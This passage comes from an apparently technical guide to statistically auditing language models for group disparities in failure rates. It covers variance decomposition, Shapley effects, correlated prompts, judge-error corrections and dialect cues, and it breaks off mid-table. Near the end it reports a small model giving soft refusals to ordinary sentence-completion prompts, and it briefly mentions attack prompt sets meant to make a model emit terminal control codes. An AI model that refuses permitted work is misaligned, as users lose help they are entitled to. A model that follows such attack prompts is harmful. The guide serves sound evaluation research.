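The other objection is that the theory requires every combination of attributes to occur. Chastaing and colleagues assume that each combination is at least some fixed positive fraction as common as it would be if the attributes were independent. In the example, the rarest cells have 10% of the questions instead of 25%, so the fraction is 0.4. A single empty cell would make it zero, which violates the assumption. Ferrere and colleagues show that a decomposition still exists when some cells are empty, but it may not be unique, and they prefer the simplest one. If there are no second-language medication questions, the simplest decomposition has no interaction, but this is based only on the three cells that occur and isn't evidence about the fourth.

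These methods can be applied to a fitted GP. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* reports that an ordinary computer can solve for every interaction exactly when there are up to about 10,000 cells. Six attributes with five values each exceed this, with 15,625 cells. But if the GP has no interactions beyond pairs, the auditor can decompose its logits one pair at a time, using only the share of questions that have each pair of values. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extends the approach to continuous attributes such as prompt length, as long as no combination in the range is too rare. Neither method depends on how the function was fitted, so the auditor can get intervals by repeating the calculation for each posterior draw. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis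 with dependent inputs* (2013) works with GPs directly and also defines an index with variance and covariance parts.

### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur recommend *Shapley effects* instead. These come from the Shapley value, a rule in economics for dividing what a team produces among its members. Here the attributes are the members, and the explained variance is what they produce. To calculate an attribute's share, we add the attributes one at a time, record how much the explained variance increases when we add that attribute, and average the increase over all possible orders.

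In the example, language explains 21.16 if we add it first. If we add it second, it raises the explained variance from 33.64 to 35.96, an increase of 2.32. The average is 11.74, or 32.6% of the total. Request type gets the remaining 67.4%. With two attributes, the formula for the share of the first is

½ × (1 + (V₁ − V₂)/V)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances explained by each attribute alone and V is the total.

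Shapley effects are never negative, always add up to the total variance and still work when some cells are empty. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) applies them to fairness because they give each attribute a share of what it contributes jointly with others, through correlation or interaction. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but six attributes have only 63 combinations, so this isn't a serious problem once the auditor has an estimate for every cell.

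The main disadvantage of Shapley effects for an audit is that an attribute can get a positive share even if it has no effect on failures. If language has no effect but has a correlation of 0.6 with request type, its share is 0.6²/2, or 18%. If all second-language writers asked about medication and all native speakers about symptoms, each attribute would get exactly 50%, whatever the real cause of the failures. Shapley effects are reasonable for describing which attributes help to predict failures, but they are a poor guide to what developers should change, because working on an attribute that has no effect would prevent no failures.

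### Designed prompts and unrealistic users

The auditor can avoid the attribution problem by assigning attributes independently. Correlated attributes in natural samples make it hard to separate the effect of a pair of attributes from the effect of each one alone. For this reason, *LLM GerryMandering* assigns every attribute independently except caste and religion.

But a fully independent design produces impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old surgeon or a man asking about his own pregnancy. The model's answers to these prompts may reflect how it handles contradictions more than how it treats surgeons or children. Removing the impossible combinations may still leave far too much weight on unusual ones.

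Political scientists have the same problem with *conjoint experiments*, in which people choose between invented candidates with random attributes. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) found that 88% of the published experiments it reviewed made every value of each attribute equally likely. In one experiment, two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in Congress.

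They reanalysed that experiment to see how a candidate's gender affects voters. These are the results for candidates for Congress:

| Distribution of the other attributes | Effect of being a woman (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Actual Democrats in Congress | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |
| Actual Republicans in Congress | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |

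The average was near zero because effects in opposite directions largely cancelled out. For presidential candidates, the choice of distribution made little difference, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes. The last two rows come from simulations based on a regression fitted to the original answers, so they depend on that regression being right. Party membership explained less than a fifth of the difference between the first two rows. The rest came from many other attributes, such as defence policy, each of which contributed a little.

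de la Cuesta and colleagues show that the distribution matters only when the attribute of interest interacts with others and the distribution of those others changes. For the health assistant, the language gap is 3 points larger for medication than for symptoms. Raising the share of medication questions from 50% to 80% therefore increases the average gap by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, from 3.5 to 4.4. Since interactions that involve the task are often large, an auditor with limited information about real use should find out first what people ask for.

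The same paper proposes three designs that use the real distribution. The most direct draws whole profiles from it, which requires knowing how often every combination occurs. Another requires only the real frequencies of each attribute and draws each attribute independently. This gives the correct average effects if there are no interactions among three or more attributes. That condition applies to effects in percentage points, so a GP without such interactions in logits satisfies it only approximately.

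The third design suits audits of language models best. It varies the attribute of interest evenly and draws everything else from real use. An auditor could take a sample of logged questions and write two versions of each, one in a native speaker's style and one in a second-language writer's. This keeps the combinations of other attributes realistic and prevents unrecorded differences between the groups from affecting the comparison. The auditor still needs access to real questions, and some rewritten questions will be implausible.

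### Reweighting to actual use

An auditor who has already tested a balanced set of prompts can reweight the estimated failure rates to the operational profile. For the health assistant, this changes the balanced average of 7.75% to the 8.2% that users experience. Reweighting also gives each group's failure rate, and so the raw gap of 9.2 points. The auditor needs only the logged frequencies of the attributes, not logged answers.

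The weighting lowers precision because some answers count much more than others. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each answer. In a balanced test of the four cells, answers from the common cells get a weight of 1.6 and the others 0.4, so a thousand answers have an effective sample size of about 735. If six attributes formed three pairs, each as strongly correlated as this one, the effective sample size would be only about 400.

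The loss of precision can be much larger with many attributes. De la Cuesta and colleagues estimated the effect of gender for Republicans, with presidential and congressional candidates combined. Reweighting the original experiment gave a 95% interval about three times as wide as the one from a design that used the real distribution from the start. An additive GP can reduce the loss by using data from related cells, but its estimates for rare combinations then depend more on the prior.

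Reweighting also assumes that the test prompts in each cell resemble the real questions there. In the earlier cell, 10% of the test prompts mentioned an unusual drug. Those failed 90% of the time and the rest failed 2% of the time, so the cell's failure rate was 10.8%. If 20% of the real questions in the cell mention such a drug, their failure rate is 19.6%, and reweighting the cell can't correct the difference. The auditor can check the assumption by testing a small sample of real questions from the most common cells and comparing their failure rates with those of the test prompts.

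### Which reference distribution answers which question?

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, point out that a functional ANOVA is unique only after the analyst has chosen a distribution for the inputs. For an audit, this choice depends on the question. The health assistant has at least four defensible language gaps:

| Question | Questions to average over | Language gap |
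|---|---|---|
| Which group does the model fail more often in use? | Each group's own questions | 9.2 points |
| How does the model treat second-language writing when the questions are the same? | An equal mix of request types for both groups | 3.5 points |
| How much lower would second-language writers' failure rate be if the model treated them like native speakers? | Second-language writers' questions | 4.4 points |
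| How much higher would native speakers' failure rate be if the model treated them like second-language writers? | Native speakers' questions | 2.6 points |

An auditor who wants to study how the model treats an attribute should use the same distribution of other attributes for every group. An equal mix is a reasonable default when the model has many different uses. If the model has one known use, the overall mix of real questions is better because it gives little weight to combinations that rarely occur. An auditor who wants to find which groups have the highest failure rates should use each group's actual questions, including the correlations between their attributes.

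The difference between 9.2 and 3.5 points is real, not a statistical artefact. Second-language writers get unacceptable answers to 12.8% of their questions. If the model treated them exactly like native speakers, this rate would fall only to 8.4%. If medication questions failed no more often than symptom questions, it would fall to 4%. An auditor who reported only the 3.5-point gap would draw attention to the less effective improvement.

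There is more than one way to split the raw gap into a part due to treatment and a part due to the mix of questions. Treatment accounts for 4.4 points and the mix for 4.8 if we measure treatment on second-language writers' questions, but 2.6 and 6.6 if we use native speakers' questions. With many attributes there are more ways to split the gap, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that standard methods, including functional ANOVA, can assign such differences to the wrong attributes.

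An audit report should therefore give the raw gap and at least one gap for a fixed mix of questions, with the weights used for each. If it also gives the estimated failure rate and uncertainty for every cell, a clinic with different patients can calculate the figures for its own mix.

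## Answers that are not independent trials

The binomial likelihood relies on the fourth independence assumption, that answers are independent given the attributes. The assumption fails when answers share something that affects failures and that the model leaves out. This commonly happens when:

- the auditor sends the same prompt many times;
- many prompts come from one template, a text with blanks such as "I take [drug] and now have [symptom]";
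- several prompts are paraphrases or translations of one question;
- several answers are turns in one conversation;
- the auditor collects many answers while the service is in one state, such as under heavy load or just after an update.

In each case the audit contains less information than the number of answers suggests.

### The design effect

Suppose an auditor collects m answers from each of k templates. Each answer counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Any two answers from the same template have correlation r. The sum of one template's answers has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

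(mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²)/m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the k templates are independent, averaging over them divides this variance by k. If the answers were also independent, the variance would be σ²/(km), so dependence multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish.

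If 10,000 answers come from 50 templates, 200 from each, and answers from the same template have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The answers then carry as much information as about 913 independent ones (10,000/10.95). If 10% of them fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 8.1% to 11.9%. Treating all 10,000 as independent would give 9.4% to 10.6%.

A correlation of r = 0.05 is large enough to matter. If answers are independent given their template's failure rate, r is the variance of the templates' failure rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. With p = 10%, the templates' rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Templates about different illnesses could easily differ that much.

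Collecting more answers from the same templates soon stops helping:

| Templates | Answers per template | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 513 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 913 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 991 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 5,128 |

With 50 templates, the last column can never exceed 50/0.05 = 1,000.

Correlations in real evaluations can be much higher. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. For Anthropic models on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of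 the same problem, so the 2,500 questions estimate the average score about as precisely as 700 independent ones would.

### Between templates or within them

The damage to the estimate of a main effect depends on whether the attribute varies between templates or within them. In the invented health assistant, request type varies between templates, because a template about symptoms can't also be about medication. Language can vary within templates if the auditor writes every question in both a native speaker's and a second-language writer's style.

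Suppose 25 of the 50 templates concern symptoms and 25 concern medication, and half the answers from each template are to second-language versions. Each comparison then has 5,000 answers on either side. If the failure rates are near 10%, an auditor who assumes independence will report a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points for both gaps. These are the correct margins:

| Comparison | Correct margin (percentage points) |
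|---|---|
| Request types | ±3.9 |
| Language groups, if the gap is the same in every template | ±1.1 |
| Language groups, if the gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 4 points | ±1.6 |

Some templates are harder than others, and the medication templates may by chance include more of the hard ones. Collecting 200 answers from each template doesn't reduce this risk. But a hard template raises the failure rate for both language groups, so its difficulty cancels out when we compare them. The variance of the language gap is then 1 − r times what it would be with independent answers. If the size of the language gap also differs between templates, the cancellation is only partial.

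With the error in the first row, a significance test at the 5% level that treats answers as independent would find an effect of request type about 55% of the time even if there were none. Leaving out the scenes also produced false positives in the audit of 738 identity pairs.

The correlation between answers to translations of the same MGSM problem makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise, but it makes a comparison of two languages more precise, because both languages have the same problems.

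### A kernel for templates

An additive GP can include the template as another component. The logit of the failure rate becomes f(x) + u, where u is the template's own effect, and the kernel gains a term:

k(x, x′) + τ² × (1 if the template is the same, 0 otherwise)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the template effects in logits. At a failure rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a τ of about 0.7, which is larger than the average effect of second-language writing in the health assistant (0.59). If the auditor repeats prompts, a similar term for prompt identity accounts for differences between prompts from the same template. Multiplying the template kernel by the language kernel lets the language gap vary from template to template.

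*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired tests are a special case of a random-effects model of this kind, and so are clustered standard errors under a further assumption. An auditor who uses the GP therefore doesn't need a separate correction afterwards. Correcting the final average also wouldn't fix the individual components, because the estimated attribute effects would already include some differences between templates.

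Adding a template term can't fix a design with only one template per request type. Suppose request-type and template effects each have a prior variance of 0.5, and the auditor knows the constant. However many answers the auditor collects, the GP splits each observed deviation equally between the request type and the template, and the posterior standard deviation of the request-type effect never falls below 0.5 logits. With 25 templates per request type, the share attributed to the request type rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/25), or 96%.

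τ is also hard to estimate from a small number of templates. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that intervals based on clustered standard errors can fail in small evaluations. It instead fits a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster. In a GP with few templates, the prior on τ will influence the intervals, so the auditor should try several priors.

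Whether to include uncertainty about templates depends on what the auditor wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The narrow interval from 9.4% to 10.6% is about right for the 50 templates alone, but the auditor needs the wider interval to cover all the questions those templates represent. NIST found that some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. An audit of who gets bad answers in actual use nearly always concerns the wider population.

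### Choosing templates and repeats

The best remedy is to cross templates with attributes wherever possible, by writing each template in every language, length and style. The auditor needs more templates for attributes that can't vary within a template.

We can also work out how many answers to collect from each. Let a new template cost C times as much as an answer. For a fixed budget, the variance of the overall failure rate is lowest when

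m = √(C(1 − r)/r)

If a template costs as much as 100 answers and r is 0.05, the best m is about 44. The budget for 50 templates with 200 answers each would pay for about 104 templates with 44 answers each. The second design has fewer than half as many answers, but they carry as much information as 1,450 independent answers, compared with 913 for the first.

### HiBayES and multilevel models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits Bayesian regressions to evaluations in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. Each level has its own effects on the logit scale, and the model pulls estimates based on little data towards the average of the level above. This is the same structure as a GP with kernels for unordered attributes and prompt identity, although HiBayES doesn't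 use GPs.

One example uses GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted 165 tasks about ten times each, for a total of 11,650 attempts. For most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which lets the success rate vary around the value the regression predicts, fitted better.

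Both statistical models already included an effect for each task, shared by all the language models and reasoning levels. The better fit of the beta-binomial therefore suggests that a task's difficulty also depends on the language model and its settings. In an audit, a single effect per template may likewise not be enough, which is a reason to include the product of the template and attribute kernels.

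Another example shows a different benefit, one easily confused with a correction for dependence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, whereas the multilevel model's estimate of overall performance is about 65%, midway between the two domains. The two figures differ only in their reference distributions, although Luettgau and colleagues describe the simple average as an overestimate.

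*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared the multilevel models with simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related answers. On an agent benchmark, the multilevel models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

### Finding related prompts from their text

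Auditors don't always know which prompts are related, especially when they reuse someone else's benchmark. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025; accepted for an ICML 2026 workshop) presents a method for inferring the groups from the prompts' text. The method converts each prompt to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose embeddings point in similar directions. Its model treats the number of groups as unknown and gives all the prompts in a group the same probability of success.

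Llewellyn and colleagues tested their method, which groups related prompts, on four sets of attacks against two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 25 times. Compared with models that ignored the groups, the new method reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. The largest reduction was for prompts that try to make Mamba output codes that control a computer terminal. They report that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method's groups largely matched human judgements of which prompts were related.

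The intervals are less useful to an auditor. For the terminal-code attacks on Pythia, the simple method gave a success rate of 21%, with an interval from 13% to 28%. The new method gave 24%, with an interval whose ends both round to 24%. This interval is so narrow because the method treats the groups in the benchmark as the only ones that matter and assumes that prompts within a group don't differ. To generalise to new kinds of attack, the auditor would have to treat the groups' success rates as draws from a wider distribution, as a random effect does.

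The method also weights every group equally, which lowered the estimate for the same attacks on Mamba from 31% to 26%. An auditor who knows the operational profile should use the weights from that profile instead.

A GP's kernel can make the correlation between two prompts' effects decline gradually as their embeddings become less similar, as in one version of *ProEval*, so the prompts don't have to be sorted into fixed groups. This suits paraphrases, which range from near-copies to loosely related questions. But if prompts in Hindi have embeddings that differ from those in English, this component and the main effect of language will explain some of the same variation in failure rate. The auditor can reduce the overlap by translating every prompt into one language before computing the embeddings.

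### Repeating the same prompt

Some auditors repeat prompts to find rare failures. One such method, *accelerated prompt stress testing*, borrows from electronics, where engineers stress components to make them fail sooner. In February 2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* described tests of four models on about 90 safety prompts, with 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero. The paper models each answer as an independent trial with a fixed failure probability for that model, prompt and temperature. It calls this an approximation and warns that uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if answers share model state or service conditions.

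The method then multiplies the average failure probability by the expected number of queries. For Gemma 3n E4B, it predicts about 5,400 harmful answers per 100,000 queries like those in the test. Dependence between answers doesn't bias this prediction, because expected values add even when the answers aren't independent. But it does affect the prediction's uncertainty and how the failures are spread over prompts.

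In September 2026, Broadwater and Broadwater showed how uneven that spread can be. When they increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 150 in a separate run, Qwen's overall failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Gemma's stayed at 0.63%. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose, but it stayed far below what we would expect if all 5,694 prompts had the same failure rate:

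| Model and answers per prompt | Failing prompts expected with one shared rate | Failing prompts observed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 5 | 1,838 | 771 |
| Qwen, 150 | 5,694 | 1,554 |
| Gemma, 5 | 177 | 84 |
| Gemma, 150 | about 3,490 | 290 |

Even among prompts with no early failures, those most similar to known failures were more likely to fail later. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the prompts' text and the five-answer results, and it did slightly better than similarity alone. Among the tenth of prompts it ranked highest, the share that failed in the longer test was 2.5 times the average for Qwen and 1.9 times the average for Gemma.

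A prompt effect describes these results well. If we model Qwen's failure probabilities with a beta distribution fitted to the five-answer results, the correlation between answers to the same prompt is about 0.63. The fitted distribution predicts that about 1,450 prompts will fail at least once in 150 answers, close to the 1,554 that did.

With this correlation, Qwen's 28,470 answers in the short test gave about as much information about the overall failure rate as 8,100 independent answers would, and the 854,100 answers in the long test gave about as much as 9,000. Collecting thirty times as many answers therefore added little information about that rate, though it revealed hundreds of prompts that sometimes fail. The estimates of 8,100 and 9,000 are probably too high, because the prompts share only 314 underlying intents and so aren't independent of one another.

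The February and September studies are consistent with each other, since both assume that answers are independent for a given prompt. An additive GP without a prompt effect makes the much stronger assumption that answers are independent given only the recorded attributes. If the correlation of 0.63 also applied to the stress tests, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts would estimate a model's average failure rate only about as precisely as 140 independent answers.

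Lowering the temperature makes answers to the same prompt more alike, which increases their correlation. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples.

### Conversations and service conditions

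The order of answers in a conversation also matters. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that an AI agent's error becomes part of the context for its next step. Suppose a model fails in 5% of turns that follow an acceptable answer and in 50% of turns that follow a failure. In the long run it fails in 9.1% of turns. If the first turn also has this failure rate, 57% of ten-turn conversations will have no failures, compared with 39% if turns were independent. The design effect for ten turns is about 2.3.

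An effect for each conversation captures part of this dependence, but it implies the same correlation between the first and last turns as between two neighbouring ones. A kernel that declines with the number of turns between two answers is more realistic. It is often simpler to give each conversation a single label, such as whether it contained any failure, and treat conversations as the independent units. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the randomness of repeated runs from the differences between tasks.

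Service conditions cause the most trouble when they vary with a prompt attribute. If an auditor runs all the Hindi prompts on Monday and all the English ones on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model in between, the auditor can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of language. The auditor should send prompts in random order, spread them over several days and record the time and model version of each answer. A kernel for the day, added to the model, can then account for any remaining differences between days.

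## Errors in the failure label and in the attribute

An auditor sees how often the judge reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. The auditor may also have only a cue to the user's group, such as a name or a dialect. The fifth independence assumption is that mistakes in identifying failures or groups occur at the same rates in every cell. When this assumption is false, the additive model can show effects that don't exist.

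### How a judge's errors create a gap

Let p be a cell's true failure rate. The judge's *sensitivity* s is the share of true failures that it labels as failures. Its *false-positive rate* a is the share of acceptable answers that it labels as failures. True failures contribute sp to the observed rate and acceptable answers contribute a(1 − p), so the observed rate is

q = sp + a(1 − p) = a + (s − a)p

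Suppose a model fails native speakers and second-language writers equally often, but the judge is less reliable on the answers to second-language writers:

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Correctly reported failures | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| False alarms | 0.95% | 3.8% |
| Observed failure rate | 5.45% | 7.3% |

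The judge reports a higher failure rate for second-language writers even though it misses more of their failures. There are 19 acceptable answers for every failure, so the reported rate depends far more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate. With 10,000 answers per group, the 95% interval for the gap in failure rates would run from about 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

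The additive model can't detect the problem from the labels alone. It fits an effect of +0.31 logits for second-language writing, with no pattern left in the residuals. Each cell has only one observed rate, which depends on three unknowns: the true failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The same data could come from a perfect judge if the true rates were 5.45% and 7.3%, or from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives in both groups if they were 5% and 7.1%. If the judge were less accurate only on medication questions from second-language writers, its errors would look like an interaction. Running the same judge again doesn't help if it repeats its mistakes.

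A judge with the same error rates in every cell distorts the results less. The false-positive rate a cancels out of any difference, so the observed gap is (s − a) times the true gap, where s is the sensitivity. Such a judge shrinks gaps in percentage points but can't create them. It can still change an interaction in logits. With 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives everywhere, the health assistant's four observed rates would be 2.78%, 4.56%, 9.90% and 14.35%, and its interaction would change from −0.25 to −0.09.

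### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the equation for q gives the true rate:

p = (q − a)/(s − a)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a paper on medical tests, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to language models that act as judges. In the example, the correction gives (5.45 − 1)/(90 − 1) = 5% for native speakers and (7.3 − 4)/(70 − 4) = 5% for second-language writers.

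The auditor has to estimate s and a separately for each group, from answers that people have also labelled. If the auditor instead uses the averages, 80% and 2.5%, for both groups, the corrected rates are 3.8% and 6.2%. The false gap grows from 1.85 to 2.4 points because the formula divides it by s − a.

Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on every kind of item avoids estimating them separately, but the assumption may be wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of items from peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. These included comparisons between two human reviewers, which the labelled set did not contain. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested.

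*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a correction with shared error rates can fail. The paper compares two language models instead of two groups of users, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with s − a = 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately avoided the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

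Fiedler recommends reporting s − a for each model and the difference between these values. For failure rates, comparing s and a separately is safer. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity (s) of 90% and a false positive rate (a) of 1% in one group, and 93% and 4% in another. Although s − a is the same in both groups, at a true failure rate of 5% the reported failure rates would be 5.45% and 8.45%.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the rate without estimating s and a. People label a random sample of answers, and the auditor subtracts the judge's average overcount in that sample from the observed rate. In the example, the judge overcounts by 0.45 points for native speakers and 2.3 points for second-language writers. A refinement called PPI++ relies less on the judge when its labels agree poorly with the human labels.

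We can use the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to work out how many human labels each method needs. The table assumes that the judge has labelled an unlimited number of answers and that the auditor wants a 95% margin of error of 1 point in each group:

| Method | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
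| Human labels without a judge | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 670 | 4,140 |
| PPI | 560 | 2,020 |
| PPI++ | 490 | 1,270 |

For second-language writers, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than twice as many human labels as using human labels alone, and even PPI++ saves only about 30%. A judge therefore saves the least human work in the group where its errors are worst. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, though, the auditor can reuse the judge's error rates in later audits as long as they stay the same.

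Few auditors can afford hundreds of human labels in every cell. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) reduce the number needed by using labels from related tasks. They studied how much three language models' answers to 186 election questions changed when the prompt stated the user's race or party. Each of their 72 tasks compared two versions of the prompt for one model. People rated the similarity of 40 pairs of answers per task, with five ratings per pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings.

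The method uses the other 71 tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ratings and adjusts the scores accordingly. It then uses the task's own 40 pairs to correct the remaining error. This produced narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. The task-specific correction is essential because a single correction shared by all tasks is biased when the judge's errors differ between them. In the earlier example, subtracting the same average overcount from both groups would not reduce the 1.85-point gap.

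The method is less suited to yes/no failures. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, labels from other tasks improve on PPI++ only if the relation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is curved. A yes/no judge gives only two scores, and a straight line always fits two points, so the auditor would need a judge that gives graded scores. At a failure rate of 5%, 40 labelled answers also contain only about two failures.

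An additive GP can include the correction in its likelihood. The probability that the judge reports a failure becomes a + (s − a)p, where p still comes from the sum of components and each group has its own s and a. The human labels help estimate s and a, and the remaining uncertainty about them carries over to the estimated effects. For a group without human labels, the prior alone determines how much of an observed gap the model attributes to the judge.

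### Evidence that judges' errors differ

The most detailed measurements are of filters that screen prompts rather than judges that label answers. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts that a language model had rewritten in five English dialects. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more harmful prompts in AAVE and Jamaican English, detecting 26.9% and 25.4% of them, compared with 30.0% in Standard American English.

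If a judge had the same error rates as NSFW-T and the true failure rate were 5% in both groups, the measured failure rate would be 18% for Standard American English and 35% for AAVE. Judges of answers may do better, because a model often replies in standard English whatever the user's dialect. This helps less if the judge also reads the prompt.

Judges' errors also vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three language models' judgments with human annotators' on whether answers complied with requests for misinformation. The models agreed with the annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. An auditor can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low, since missed failures lower it and false alarms raise it.

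*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately for hate-speech moderation. One safety model flagged 40–50% of harmless test cases in ten of eleven languages, but it protected users least in romanised Hindi and Arabic. A judge that made the same errors would make a language model look safer in those two languages than it is.

Few researchers check a judge model's labels for errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention language models as judges, but only 33 used them in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge model.

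Some apparent differences between groups in a judge's error rate come from the test cases. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. On sentences matched across groups, the differences in false positives largely disappeared, but differences in missed hate speech remained. Matched sentences are the right test of whether a judge treats groups differently. To correct a failure rate, however, an auditor needs the judge's error rates on the answers each group actually gets, including kinds of answer that only one group gets.

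Some evidence also suggests that errors are fairly uniform. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of individual people and found that the disagreement rate varied little between demographic groups in three datasets. The largest difference was in one dataset where the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other groups 23–30% of the time. These are groups of raters, not users, but the choice of raters can change the corrected failure rate because both Rogan–Gladen and PPI treat human labels as the truth.

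### Names, stated identities and dialects

Auditors often study a user attribute by adding a cue to the prompt and seeing how the answers change. Adding a name changes little else about the prompt, but stating an identity adds at least a sentence, and using a dialect changes the wording. These last two cues can therefore alter the prompt's length, tone or difficulty as well as the user's apparent group.

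In a large OpenAI experiment, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The experiment covered six models, two genders and four racial groups. Response quality, such as accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly. A language model acting as judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers, although the rate exceeded 2% for stories written by an older model. The judge's ratings matched human ratings well for gender but less well for race, so the results for race are less certain.

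Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identities with dialects. They asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, the prompt began with a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." In the other three, the prompt had no profile, and the instruction was in standard English, AAVE or Singlish (Singaporean English). The sentence to complete was always in standard English.

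Qwen never refused. Gemma gave 13,206 answers, about 2,200 per condition, and 1,743 of them counted as refusals. Only 38 were explicit refusals. The rest were "soft" refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. From the published counts, we can calculate approximate rates of soft refusal:

| Cue | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no profile | 4% |
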